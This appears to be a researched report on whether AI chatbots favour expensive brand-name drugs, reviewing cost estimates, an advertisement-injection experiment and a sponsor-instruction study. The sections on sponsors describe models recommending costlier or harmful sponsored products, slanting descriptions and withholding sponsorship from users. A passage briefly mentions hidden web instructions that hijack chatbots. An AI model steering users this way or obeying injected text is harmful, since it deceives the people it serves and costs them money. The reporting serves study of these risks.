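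Parikh suspects that the models pick up the preferences of the other AI models that judge which answers are better. In the one case that allowed a test, preference optimisation moved a model's picks by 8 points towards the brands that its judge, GPT-4o, recommends (90% interval 2 to 14 points). All three open models came from one laboratory, and in one of them the change appeared at a later stage when Parikh sampled answers instead of calculating probabilities. Still, the results show that later training can change which brand a model recommends as well as how strongly it favours one. A drug's prominence on the web may therefore matter less than which medical answers a judging model rates highly.

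In a small check in the same study, Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 a search tool and asked it for recommendations in all 42 categories. It answered every time without searching. If chatbots treat questions about medicines the same way, a product's past prominence could affect their answers through training even when they can search for current information.

### Counts of drug companies in chatbots' answers

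A June 2026 count suggests a link between advertising and chatbots' answers about medicines. 5W, a communications firm, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews more than 60 questions and recorded which drug companies the answers cited. It ran each question five times on each service in a fresh session. EMARKETER's *AI citations reward pharma brands with stronger consumer visibility, name recognition* reports that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, which make the best-known weight-loss drugs, had the largest share of citations in that category. AbbVie, which spends heavily on television advertising, ranked among the leaders for immune-system drugs. According to EMARKETER, brand prominence, advertising exposure and consumer use drive the citations.

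The count can't show how much AbbVie's commercials contributed to its position, because companies that advertise heavily also tend to sell a lot and attract news coverage. The choice of questions is another problem. According to 5W's *Pharma Rx AI Visibility Index 2026* (2026), they included "what company makes Humira", to which the correct answer is AbbVie. 5W says it did not frame its questions as requests for help in choosing a treatment. The firm also has a commercial interest in persuading companies that their visibility in AI answers matters.

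An earlier count by the same firm found the opposite pattern for medicines sold without a prescription. 5W's *The Private Label AI Advantage* (2026) covered 25 brands and 64 questions, and found that chatbots cited shops' own brands 1.8 times as often as national ones. The shops' brands led in all six categories. 5W describes these figures as modelled, which is a reason for caution, but if they are even roughly right, chatbots have no fixed preference for the heavily advertised product.

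The result is also consistent with names having an effect. A shop's own ibuprofen is a cheap equivalent, like a generic prescription drug, but it has a name that shoppers and journalists can use to recommend it. The web has plenty of advice to buy the shop's version instead of Advil, and far less about which company's generic nifedipine to ask for.

### An experiment to separate promotion from familiarity

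Promotion is one of the ways in which a name becomes familiar, so comparing famous brands with obscure ones can't separate the two. Researchers would need to control what a model reads about each product. They could do this by inventing a set of ingredients, each with four equivalent products under invented brand names, and adding passages about them to the training text of an open model such as OLMo. For each ingredient, they would assign the four names at random to these conditions:

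| | Advertising copy | Neutral medical text |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mentions | Product A | Product B |
| 100 mentions | Product C | Product D |

The passages would give all four products the same price and medical properties. After training, the researchers would ask the model to recommend a product for many simulated patients. If only familiarity matters, the model should choose A and B about equally often, and both more often than C and D. If promotional language has an effect of its own, the model should choose A more often than B, even though both names appeared equally often in its training.

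Adding a fifth product, sold under the ingredient's name and identified only by its manufacturer, would test the explanation based on names. If the passages mentioned this product 1,000 times in neutral text and the model still chose B, the number of mentions could not be the reason. Repeating the questions before and after preference optimisation would show whether that stage created the preference, strengthened it or only made the answers more uniform.

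This experiment would not show how much of a real brand's familiarity comes from advertising. To study that, researchers could compare brands approved at about the same time, some with a large television campaign and some without, by counting how often each name appears in web text from before and after the campaign. If only the advertised names became much more common, promotion could plausibly be reaching the models' training data.

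## The estimated cost of following the recommendations

Wanjek reports the researchers' estimate that, across the prescriptions they analysed, replacing the real mix of products with the models' choices would raise pharmacies' yearly acquisition costs by $55.6 million. Pace gives the same dollar figure. But Wanjek puts the increase at roughly eleven times the original total, while Pace puts it at over 1%, a discrepancy of about a factor of a thousand.

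### How the simulation works

The simulation starts with a year of real prescriptions. The researchers multiply the number of prescriptions for each product by what a pharmacy pays for it. They then repeat the calculation with the products that the models chose, keeping the prescriptions and ingredients the same. The difference between the two totals is the estimated cost of following the recommendations.

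In an invented example with 1,000 nifedipine prescriptions, a pharmacy pays $15 for a month of the generic and $300 for a month of the brand. Currently, 5% of patients get the brand, and the model recommends it for 97.5%.

| | Generic, at $15 | Brand, at $300 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual mix | 950 | 50 | $29,250 |
| Model's choices | 25 | 975 | $292,875 |

The second bill is ten times the first, so the increase of $263,625 is nine times the first.

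The result depends on the price gap and on how few patients currently take the brand. If half the patients already took it, the first bill would be $157,500, and the model's choices would less than double it.

No patient in the simulation takes more medicine or a different ingredient, so the whole increase comes from price. The simulation leaves out other care, such as tests and referrals. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) describes a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those that physicians recommended.

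Discontinued products have no current acquisition cost, so the researchers would have to leave those recommendations out, use an old price or move to the model's second choice. If many first choices were discontinued, that decision could change the total noticeably.

### Eleven times or 1%

The $55.6 million increase implies a very different starting point depending on which account is right:

| Reading | Original yearly cost | Cost with the models' choices |
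|---|---|---|
| The increase is eleven times the original | about $5.1 million | about $60.7 million |
| The new total is eleven times the original | about $5.6 million | about $61.2 million |
| The increase is 1% of the original | about $5.56 billion | about $5.62 billion |

Wanjek's wording best fits the first reading, since "roughly eleven times the original total" comes right after the increase. The second is also possible, because writers often use such phrases loosely. The difference matters little, since the models' choices would multiply the cost on either reading.

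The 1% reading is much harder to believe. JST says drug costs could rise "markedly" (著しく) if people followed the recommendations, which would be an odd description of a 1% increase.

Drug prices also make an elevenfold result more plausible than a 1% increase. About nine in ten US prescriptions are filled with generics, and the share must be higher among drugs that have a generic. With the proportions in the nifedipine example, a 1% increase would require the brand to cost only about 1% more than the generic, while an elevenfold result would require it to cost 25 to 30 times as much. That larger gap is plausible for old drugs, since a pharmacy may pay a few cents for a generic tablet and several dollars for the brand.

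The 1% figure could still be right if a few very expensive drugs dominated the spending and the models chose the same products for them as doctors already do, because the total would then barely change. Judging by JST's description, this is unlikely.

The $55.6 million is roughly 0.01% of the hundreds of billions of dollars the US spends on prescription drugs each year, so the 1% figure is also wrong if Pace meant a share of all US drug spending.

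The smaller figure could come from a misread comma. An elevenfold increase is 1,100%, and Italian uses the comma as a decimal point, so an Italian reader could take "1,100%" to mean 1.1%, which is "over 1%". This is only a conjecture, but it would explain why two accounts with the same dollar figures give such different proportions.

### What the dollar figure covers

An original total of about $5 million is tiny for the United States. At an average of $10 per prescription, it would pay for about half a million prescriptions, and American pharmacies fill several billion a year. So the $55.6 million can't be the extra amount the whole country would pay, although Pace's description of it as an increase in US drug spending gives that impression.

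The multiple is more informative than the dollar figure, but it doesn't apply to the whole country's drug bill either. Most US drug spending goes to brands that have no generic, and a model that recommends one of those doesn't raise the price paid for that ingredient. If drugs with generics accounted for an eighth of national spending, an elevenfold increase in that part alone would more than double the entire bill, and insurers would intervene long before that happened.

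A total can also hide large differences between drugs. If a single ingredient accounted for $50 million of the increase, the cost of all the others together might only have doubled. A doctor who prescribes mostly blood-pressure tablets would want separate figures for them, because the average multiple could be far too high or too low.

### The most expensive option

24 Канал reports that, compared with doctors' standard prescriptions, the chatbots chose the most expensive options on the market in 74.5% of cases. No other account of the study gives this figure, and its meaning is unclear. The chatbot's first choice may have been the most expensive product with that ingredient, or it may only have cost more than the product doctors usually prescribe.

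The same article reports that 29.7% of the models' responses matched doctors' actual prescriptions. On the second reading, none of these responses could be among the 74.5%, because a product that matches the doctors' choice can't also cost more than it. But the two percentages add up to 104.2%. On the first reading, the groups can overlap, because the product that doctors prescribe most is sometimes also the most expensive one. The first reading is therefore more likely, unless the researchers calculated the two percentages from different sets of responses, for instance by leaving out products without a known price.

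If the models did choose the most expensive product 74.5% of the time, that rate is far above the roughly 18% expected from random picks.

The figure would also narrow down how often the models chose brands first, which other accounts describe only as "mostly" or "often". The most expensive product is nearly always a brand, so if the figure is right, brands made up at least about three-quarters of first choices. This inference is tentative because the figure comes from a single outlet, which also misdescribed the study's 97.5% figure.

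A model that favours familiar names will usually recommend the most expensive product even if it has no information about prices. The study therefore doesn't show that AI deliberately picks the most expensive drugs, as a caption in the article says it does. The percentage also doesn't reflect the size of the price difference, so a brand that costs five cents more than its generic counts the same as one that costs $285 more.

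### What pharmacists would dispense

The simulation assumes that patients receive every product the models recommend. In the United States, generic substitution would often prevent that. In the nifedipine example, if doctors prescribed all 975 of the model's brand recommendations and pharmacists replaced nine in ten with the generic, about 98 patients would receive the brand. The total cost would be about $43,000, which is 47% more than the actual mix costs. Without substitution, the total would be ten times the cost of the actual mix.

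Pharmacists' substitution of generics for brand-name drugs may also make the cost comparison unfair. If the real mix comes from dispensing records, part of the elevenfold gap reflects that substitution. A fairer test would compare the models' choices with the prescriptions doctors wrote, or apply the same rate of substitution to the models' choices and the doctors' prescriptions.

A patient can still insist on the brand even when the doctor allows substitution and an equivalent generic exists. Chatbots could make this more common, because someone who has just read a recommendation for Procardia XL may be suspicious of a tablet with another name.

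The price difference is so large that even small gaps could matter. If only 1% of the recommendations in the simulation led to the same change in what patients received, the cost would rise by about $556,000, or around 11% of the original cost.

### What insurers would cover

Insurers can steer patients towards cheaper products by refusing to cover a brand, requiring approval before they pay for it (prior authorisation), or requiring the patient to try a cheaper drug first (step therapy). Many also charge patients less for generics, and some make a patient who insists on a brand pay the difference in price. These rules would block some of the models' recommendations and shift the cost of others onto patients.

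But insurers do not always prefer the generic. *The IRA Fixed One Medicare Part D Distortion* (Platt, 2026) describes how private Medicare Part D plans favoured expensive brand-name drugs for multiple sclerosis for years after generics arrived. Part D is the drug coverage in the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people.

Before 2024, once a patient's drug costs for the year passed a certain threshold, the plan paid only 15% of any further costs, the federal government paid 80%, and the patient paid 5%. A brand-name drug with a high list price had two advantages for the plan over a generic. The patient passed the threshold sooner, and the manufacturer paid the plan a rebate.

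Platt cites a 2020 analysis by the drug-pricing research group 46brooklyn of Copaxone, a brand of the multiple sclerosis drug glatiramer. A plan paid $13,187 a year for a patient on the brand and $21,226 for one on the generic. Covering the more expensive brand therefore saved the plan $8,039 a year, while patients and the government paid more.

The Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law, changed these incentives by raising the plans' share of costs above the threshold to 60%, so high-priced drugs now cost them much more. In 2025 the plans moved to near-universal coverage of generic multiple sclerosis drugs, according to research in *JAMA Health Forum* that tracked four of the drugs from 2013. Platt notes that this shift did not happen in every class of drugs. Patients also faced narrower lists of covered drugs and higher upfront costs.

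If a chatbot had recommended Copaxone to a Part D patient in 2020, it would have matched many plans' preference for the brand. The pharmacy's acquisition cost would have gone up and the plan's cost would have gone down. In 2025, the patient's plan would have been more likely to prefer the generic. An estimate based on acquisition cost can't capture the plan's savings in 2020 or the later change in plans' preferences.

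### How much rebates would change the estimate

Rebates make the simulation overstate the cost to insurers, because the model's choices include many more brands than the actual mix. If the manufacturer in the nifedipine example paid a $140 rebate on each month's supply of the brand, its net price would fall from $300 to $160. The actual mix would then cost $22,250 and the model's choices $156,375, about seven times as much instead of ten times.

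A large rebate therefore reduces the multiple, but most of it remains. To bring the increase down to 1%, the rebate would have to eliminate almost all of the price difference between the brand and the generic. This can happen, as it did for plans covering Copaxone, but government payments covered much of the difference in that case.

### Who would pay

Wanjek writes that consumers, insurers and governments would pay more. The pharmacy pays first, when it buys the drug, and then recovers the money from the insurer and the patient.

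For an insured patient, the extra cost depends on the plan. Someone who pays a flat $10 for generics and $40 for brands pays $30 more a month for the brand, and the insurer covers the rest of the difference. Someone who pays a quarter of the price has a larger increase. Medicare Part D caps what a patient pays for covered drugs each year. The cap was $2,000 in 2025 and rises with inflation. Once a patient reaches it, the plan, the government and the manufacturer bear any further cost of choosing a brand. Insurers recover their share through premiums, so patients who don't ask chatbots about medicines would also pay a little more.

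People without insurance are the most exposed to these costs because they receive no insurer's rebate and have no plan that would refuse to cover the brand. Pharmacists can still give them a generic instead, and many people would ask about something cheaper if they saw a $300 price. The greater danger may be that some go without the medicine because they believe the expensive product is the only one. The simulation would not count this harm, since it assumes patients fill every prescription.

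Other countries have different safeguards. In England, doctors write most prescriptions by ingredient, but pharmacists normally have to dispense the brand if the doctor prescribes it by name. A chatbot that led doctors to write brand names could therefore raise spending more there than in the United States, at least per prescription. The National Health Service would bear the extra cost, because patients pay either a flat charge or nothing. Since October 2024, Japan has charged patients part of the price difference if they choose certain older brands over a generic without a medical reason, so a patient there who followed a chatbot's advice to choose one of those brands would pay some of the extra cost directly.

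## Experiments that add an advertisement or a sponsor

The five models in the Osaka audit favoured brand-name drugs, probably without seeing any advertisement. In two other experiments from 2026, researchers added commercial pressure. A team from Harvard and the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York put drug advertisements in front of medical questions. Another, from Princeton University and the University of Washington, told models to favour airlines that paid a commission. Both teams chose which product to promote, so they could measure the effect of promotion directly, which a correlation between recommendations and Google results doesn't allow.

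### Drug advertisements before a medical question

*Ad-verse Effects*, by Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026. The researchers wanted to know whether drug advertising could influence models' treatment recommendations, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Arzneimittelwerbung beeinflusst Therapieempfehlungen von KI-Chatbots* (2026). Companies such as OpenAI had begun to show advertisements, and both doctors and patients were increasingly asking chatbots about medicine.

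The team tested the February 2026 versions of twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 clinical cases written by physicians, and analysed 258,559 responses. Shryock reports that the models received each case either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The patient's details and the treatment options stayed the same. The Swiss doctor Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, adds that in the main experiment the models had to choose between four drugs, and that the advertisement described its product but contained no request for a recommendation.

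The models chose a drug 35% of the time without an advertisement for it and 47.6% of the time with one. Picking at random among four drugs would give 25%, so the models already leaned slightly towards the drugs that the team advertised. Without the advertisement, about 650 of every 1,000 answers would have gone to one of the other three drugs. The advertisement shifted a net 126 of those, or roughly one in five, to the advertised drug.

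The four options were different drugs, whereas the Osaka audit compared products with the same active ingredient. Generic substitution at the pharmacy would undo much of the preference that the audit found, but it wouldn't undo a change from one ingredient to another, because a pharmacist normally can't switch a patient to a different drug for the same condition without asking the doctor.

### Dapagliflozin for heart failure

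Shryock counts four cases in which the advertised drug went from none of the answers to all of them. Jeannot calls these four "combinations" and gives the example of dapagliflozin for heart failure, where two models switched. Each of the four is therefore almost certainly a pair of one case and one model, not a case in which all twelve models switched. About 1% of the 396 such pairs (33 cases × 12 models) switched completely. If every pair counted equally, these complete switches contributed only about one percentage point of the overall rise, and the rest came from smaller shifts.

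Doctors prescribe the diabetes drug dapagliflozin for heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs, because it makes a hospital stay less likely. Empagliflozin is a therapeutic alternative that works the same way. In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman with heart failure needs one of these drugs, and both are among the model's four options. Without an advertisement, the model chooses empagliflozin every time. When a labelled advertisement for dapagliflozin appears above the same case, it chooses dapagliflozin every time. A cardiologist who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to object to it.

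A flip like this can come from a small push, because at a low temperature even a narrow lead decides nearly every answer. Suppose that the model is split between these two drugs and that the advertisement multiplies the odds of dapagliflozin by 1.5:

| | Model's probability for dapagliflozin | Answers naming it, temperature close to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No advertisement | 45% | almost 0% |
| Advertisement | 55% | almost 100% |

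At a temperature of 1, the same push would raise the share of answers from 45% to 55%. Four complete flips are thus weak evidence that advertisements override a model's medical training. They may be cases in which two good drugs were nearly tied.

### Why the comparison supports a causal claim

Groups of people always differ in ways that could affect the result of an experiment, so researchers assign treatments at random to make it unlikely that one group differs systematically from the other. With a model, unlike a doctor, they can present the same case again with no memory of the last answer and change only the advertisement. The drug is equally famous and the patient equally ill both times, so neither can explain a difference between the answers.

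The remaining variation comes from the software's random choice of tokens, and repeating the question reduces its effect. If a model's true rate of choosing a drug is 35%, 300 answers will normally give a rate between 30% and 40%. A rate of 47.6% would be very unlikely by chance. The evidence that advertising changes the answer is therefore much stronger here than in the audit, where brand status, age and visibility varied together.

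The comparison is less informative about which part of the advertisement worked. It could have been the promotional claims, or just the appearance of the drug's name shortly before the question. Models tend to reuse words from their input, so an encyclopedia entry on dapagliflozin might have had some of the same effect. A third condition, with a neutral passage of the same length about the same drug, would separate the two explanations. If the neutral passage raised the drug's share just as much, it would be misleading to call advertising the cause, even though an advertisement would still raise the share.

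The size of the effect is also less certain than 258,559 responses might suggest, because they come from 33 cases, and other drugs or advertisements could give a larger or smaller average. Jeannot notes that the researchers inserted a single advertisement directly into the question and asked only one question per conversation. Real conversations run longer, and a user can ask why the chatbot recommended one drug over another.

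### Large differences between companies

The effect varied widely between models. According to Jeannot, the advertisement raised the choice of the promoted drug by more than 20 percentage points in all three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models. It had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models in the test, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The average effect therefore depends heavily on which models a study includes.

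The experiment can't explain the spread, because the researchers varied the advertisement and not how companies built their models. One possible reason is that developers train models, to different degrees, to distrust text from third parties. A web page may contain hidden instructions meant to take control of a chatbot that reads it, and training against such instructions could also weaken an advertisement's influence. The Claude results show that a model can read a drug advertisement and still give much the same answers as before.

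### How often the answers mentioned the advertisement

In a subset of the experiment, the models explained their choice in free text. Only 29.9% of these explanations mentioned the advertisement, from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' stated confidence did not change, so a reader could not have used it as a warning sign. Omar told Shryock's publication that the influence "could be easy to miss" because the answers still looked medically sound.

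The low figure does not quite prove concealment, because the advertisement was part of the question and someone who pastes one in presumably knows it is there. The figure would matter more in a product where the model receives promotional text that the user never sees.

Jeannot also reports that answers choosing the promoted drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other answers. Part of this gap would exist even if the advertisement had no influence. An advertisement for dapagliflozin presumably lists its real benefits, and any model that picks dapagliflozin will give some of the same benefits as reasons. The fairer comparison is with answers that chose dapagliflozin when there was no advertisement.

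### Supplements and clearly worse drugs

The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or for drugs clearly worse than the alternatives. Mount Sinai's *Drug Ads Can Influence AI Treatment Recommendations, Study Finds* (2026) likewise stresses that the models favoured the advertised drug even when several options were appropriate.

The arithmetic of the heart-failure example would produce much the same result even without safety training. If an advertisement multiplies the odds of a drug being recommended by 1.5, a drug at 45% rises to 55% and may overtake its rival, while a useless supplement at 1% rises to 1.5% and still almost never appears. If this explains the result, the protection comes from the gap between how often the model recommends good and bad options, and it would be weaker for conditions where the evidence is thin and the model has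 no strong favourite.

The null result is reassuring about safety but provides little evidence about cost. Two drugs can suit a patient equally well and differ greatly in price, especially if only one has a generic. The researchers did not examine whether the changed recommendations affected costs, prescriptions, or patients' decisions or health.

### Models told to favour a sponsor

The drug advertisements contained no request to promote a product, but Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what happens when the company that runs a chatbot asks the model to promote certain products. They used norms of cooperative conversation and US advertising rules to list seven ways in which a sponsor's interest can conflict with a user's. These include recommending an overpriced product, hiding a product's flaws, and recommending something harmful.

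The researchers mainly tested flight booking. They wrote a system prompt, which is text that a company adds before a conversation and that users normally don't see. In it, they told the model that certain airlines paid the company a commission and suggested, but did not require, that it prioritise them. A user then asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

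The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial. If one airline had always been the sponsor, a model that already tended to recommend that airline would have appeared to be following the company's instructions. With random sponsors, that tendency helps the sponsored flight in some trials and hurts it in others, so it cancels out on average.

Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The rates for some of the newest models in the test were:

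| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

Even 28% is high for a flight whose only difference makes it worse for the customer. The companies rank differently than in the drug experiment, where Gemini models shifted the most. Following a company's suggestion and being swayed by an advertisement may be separate weaknesses, or the rankings may differ because the two teams tested different model versions.

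The models treated richer customers worse, recommending the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users whose requests suggested a privileged background and to 48.6% of those who seemed disadvantaged. Letting a model reason before answering widened this gap, mainly because the rate for privileged users rose by about 17 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight to 74% of privileged users. The paper gives both 27% and 0% for disadvantaged users, but only 0% fits the model's overall average of 37%.

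In the Osaka audit, by contrast, the patient's circumstances hardly changed the first choice. One likely reason for the difference is that the flight list showed prices, which a model can compare with the customer's budget.

### Weighing the fare against the commission

Wu and colleagues also tried to measure how much the models responded to each side's interest. They varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the customer's wealth from $400 to $200,000, and fitted this formula to the models' choices:

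P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (c₁ − c₂)/w + γ × r × c₂)

Here c₁ is the price of the cheap flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The researchers wanted to find α, the model's basic inclination to recommend the sponsor; β, its sensitivity to the customer's loss; and γ, its sensitivity to the company's gain.

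Suppose the flights cost $320 and $600. The term after β is −280/1,000, or −0.28, for a customer with $1,000, and −0.0014 for one with $200,000. A model with a large β will therefore recommend the $320 flight to the poorer customer but give little weight to the extra $280 for the richer one. At a commission of 10%, the company earns $60 if either customer buys the $600 flight.

Nearly all the models had a moderate or high baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor. Most also responded to the customer's loss, but less consistently to the size of the commission. Their recommendations therefore seem to have depended mostly on the suggestion itself, and only loosely on what it was worth to the company. The researchers caution that a model that already recommends the sponsor almost every time has little room to do so more often when the commission rises.

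Reasoning made a large difference for some models. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.1's basic inclination was 0.93 when it answered directly and 0.33 when it reasoned first. For Grok 4.1 Fast, it was 1.00 either way.

In the next test, customers could afford only the cheap flight, but the models still recommended the expensive, sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average. When the customer couldn't afford either flight, the average was 31.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended the sponsored flight to 93.3% of the disadvantaged users.

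Two rewordings of the company's suggestion made no significant difference, so the results don't depend on one particular phrasing. Stronger instructions did have an effect. When the researchers told the models to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally, most models shifted in the expected direction, but not completely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini were exceptions. They recommended the sponsor more often under nearly every instruction, often more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer. The researchers did not establish why. Perhaps any further mention of whose interests to serve made the sponsorship more prominent.

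*Just Ask for a Table* (2026), by a separate team, repeated four of the experiments on twelve models. It reports a basic inclination for GPT-3.5 within four percentage points of the original. It also describes three faults that can go unnoticed in the experiment's code because the original paper's description doesn't rule them out, which is a reason not to rely on small differences between models.

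### Customers who had already chosen

In another experiment, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. The models could have just made the booking, but GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in all of them.

Mentioning another flight can be useful, so Wu and colleagues also checked how the models described it. Since the sponsors were random, an honest comparison should favour the sponsored flight at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more positively in about 95% of the answers that mentioned it. The slant came from tone and omission, as the researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers in any model's answers.

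Some models omitted the price, including Qwen-3 Next, which did so in up to 49% of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight, depending on the user and on whether the model reasoned first. Far more models didn't disclose the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 omitted it from 81% to 99% of such answers, and Claude 4.5 Opus omitted it from 95% to 100%, although Claude always included the price.

Claude's result contrasts with that of its successor, Opus 4.6, which mentioned the drug advertisement more often than any other model in the Mount Sinai experiment. This may be because the drug advertisement appeared in the question, while the airlines' sponsorship was in the company's private instructions, which models often learn not to reveal. If so, how often a model discloses advertising in one product is a poor guide to how often it will in another.

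The results were worse for harmful products than for the supplements in the drug experiment. GPT-5.1 recommended sponsored services likely to hurt the user, such as predatory lenders, 71% of the time. Loans and supplements are hard to compare, but the difference in method probably matters. A request from the company influences a model more than a paragraph of advertising does, because developers train models to follow such requests.

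The closest parallel for medicines would be a chatbot run by a pharmacy or a drug company. A pharmacy chain, rather than a famous brand, could be the sponsor and tell its chatbot to favour the chain's own ibuprofen. Customers who followed the advice would save money.

### Effects on what people choose

Neither experiment had human buyers, but *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises a study that did. Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,012 participants and preregistered them, fixing their plan before collecting data. They randomly selected which e-books to sponsor. People picked the sponsored books substantially more often when a chatbot actively tried to persuade them than when a traditional search page displayed those books prominently.

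The researchers then offered participants a choice between keeping their book and taking a dollar. People who had talked to the chatbot did not give up their books significantly more often, so there was no clear sign that they valued their books less after being persuaded. This suggests that sponsored recommendations can change choices without obvious regret. The finding may not apply to drugs, even those that suit a patient equally well, because a patient can't easily tell whether another drug would have worked as well for less money, whereas a reader can judge a book after a few pages. Active persuasion is also stronger than anything in the Mount Sinai advertisements.

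### Advertisements in ChatGPT

Whether the two experiments apply to real chatbots depends largely on the text those chatbots receive. The drug experiment applies only if that text includes an advertisement, and the flight experiment only if it includes an instruction to favour sponsors.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test that began in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. By August, OpenAI had launched advertisements in five more countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan. OpenAI says that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". It labels each advertisement as sponsored and separates it visually from the answer. It matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to advertisements.

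If OpenAI keeps this promise, it gives ChatGPT no instruction like the one in the flight experiment. The conditions of the drug experiment are harder to rule out, because OpenAI does not state in this announcement whether the model ever receives the advertisement's text. According to *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT*, an explainer by another company, the advertisement appears below the answer. The software could then write the answer first and add the advertisement afterwards, in which case the advertisement could not have affected the answer.

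The advertisement could still affect the answer to the user's next question, because chatbot software normally sends the model the whole conversation so far. If the software included the advertisement in that text, the model would read it shortly before the question, much as in the Mount Sinai experiment. If the software left it out, each answer would be the same as without advertising. Users can't tell which version they have, because both look the same on the screen.

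OpenAI also said that during the test, advertisements would not be eligible to appear near sensitive or regulated topics, including health and mental health. Under that rule, someone who asked ChatGPT about heart failure would see no advertisement beside the answer. The rule may have two gaps. First, OpenAI stated it for the test and promised to expand as its safeguards matured, and the August update on new countries does not repeat it. Second, the rule depends on software that recognises health topics. A question about dapagliflozin is easy to classify, but the software might miss a request for a travel sickness remedy in a question about what to pack for a trip.

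Anthropic's Claude, by contrast, is free of advertisements, according to the same explainer. If that is still true, the models that best resisted the drug advertisements belong to a service that doesn't show any.

### Advertising in tools for doctors

A rule against advertisements near health topics would not work for a chatbot that answers only medical questions and is funded by advertising, such as OpenEvidence, the free service for US clinicians. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* quotes an article that describes OpenEvidence as using advertising revenue "to offer access without charge". EBSCO sells competing products to hospitals and libraries, so it has an interest in making this sound alarming.

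Its argument rests on an existing standard for medical journals. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises against selling advertisements intended to appear next to editorial content about the same product. According to EBSCO, some AI tools for clinicians now sell such advertisements. The journal rule protects readers' trust that nobody has paid for the article, and the same concern applies when a doctor reads an answer about heart failure beside an advertisement for dapagliflozin.

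The Mount Sinai team did not test specialised medical tools, so its figures can't be applied to OpenEvidence. A tool that draws its answers from journal articles might be harder to sway than a general chatbot, and the company may keep advertisements out of the model's input. That would protect the tool's answers, but doctors, who were targets of drug advertising long before chatbots existed, still see the advertisements while choosing a drug.

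## Comparisons with doctors' decisions

A chatbot that favours expensive brands, or that changes its answer after reading an advertisement, could still recommend cheaper care than a doctor and be harder to sway. Doctors sometimes order tests that patients don't need, and drug companies have spent decades trying to influence what doctors prescribe. Whether models would make medicine more expensive depends on what the people they advise, or might replace, would have done without them. A 2026 study in *NEJM AI* compared models with doctors directly, but it covered tests and referrals, not drug products.

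### Care plans for the same 200 visits

Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University and their colleagues used doctors' notes from 200 outpatient and emergency visits in the United States. They gave 24 AI systems the information each patient had presented with and compared the plan each system wrote with the one the treating doctor had recorded, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026). Twenty of the systems were general-purpose models and four were specialised medical ones. The notes came from MTSamples, a public collection that leaves out patients' identities, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026).

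Separate language models then listed the orders in both sets of plans and priced the tests and referrals at Medicare's 2026 rates. The general-purpose models' plans cost $314 per visit on average, 3.2 times the doctors' $97. TechTarget gives the totals and the cost of tests, and the remainder is the cost of referrals:

| Average per visit | Doctors | Models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | $71 | $176 | 2.5 |
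| Referrals | $26 | $138 | 5.3 |
| Total | $97 | $314 | 3.2 |

The average cost of the recommended drugs ranged from $209 to $599 per visit across the models, so even the lowest average was more than twice the doctors'. The medical systems' recommendations were no cheaper than those of the general-purpose systems.

Much of the extra testing came from the 133 of 200 visits in which the doctor had ordered no tests. According to TechTarget, the models added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, or roughly 60 to 105 of them, depending on the system. Stanford Health Policy says less precisely that every AI system recommended testing in those visits, which could be read as meaning that each system did so every time. The added tests were often standard panels, such as a blood count, a cholesterol test and a thyroid test.

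The models also recommended nearly twice as many new medicines as the doctors, according to Stanford Health Policy. TechTarget gives a single range for prescriptions and referrals, two to five times the doctors' level. The two accounts agree if the lower figure is for prescriptions and the higher one is for referrals, which would fit the table.

None of those medicines contributed to the $314, because the researchers left out drug prices (Makarova, 2026, *Нейросети советуют больше анализов, чем врачи*). Their calculation therefore treated a plan with a $300 brand as costing the same as one with a $15 generic. The study supports a wider pattern of costly advice, but it provides no evidence about brands. The models in the *NEJM AI* study recommended more care, while those in the Osaka audit recommended expensive versions of a fixed treatment. A model with both tendencies would recommend more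 medicines and more expensive versions of each.

### Whether the extra care was wasteful

The researchers compare the models' plans to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The results are similar, but fear of lawsuits can't explain the models' plans. A more likely cause is that the models were given only the doctors' notes. A doctor who examines someone with back pain and finds nothing alarming can decide to wait a few weeks, but may leave out of the note the details that made a scan seem unnecessary.

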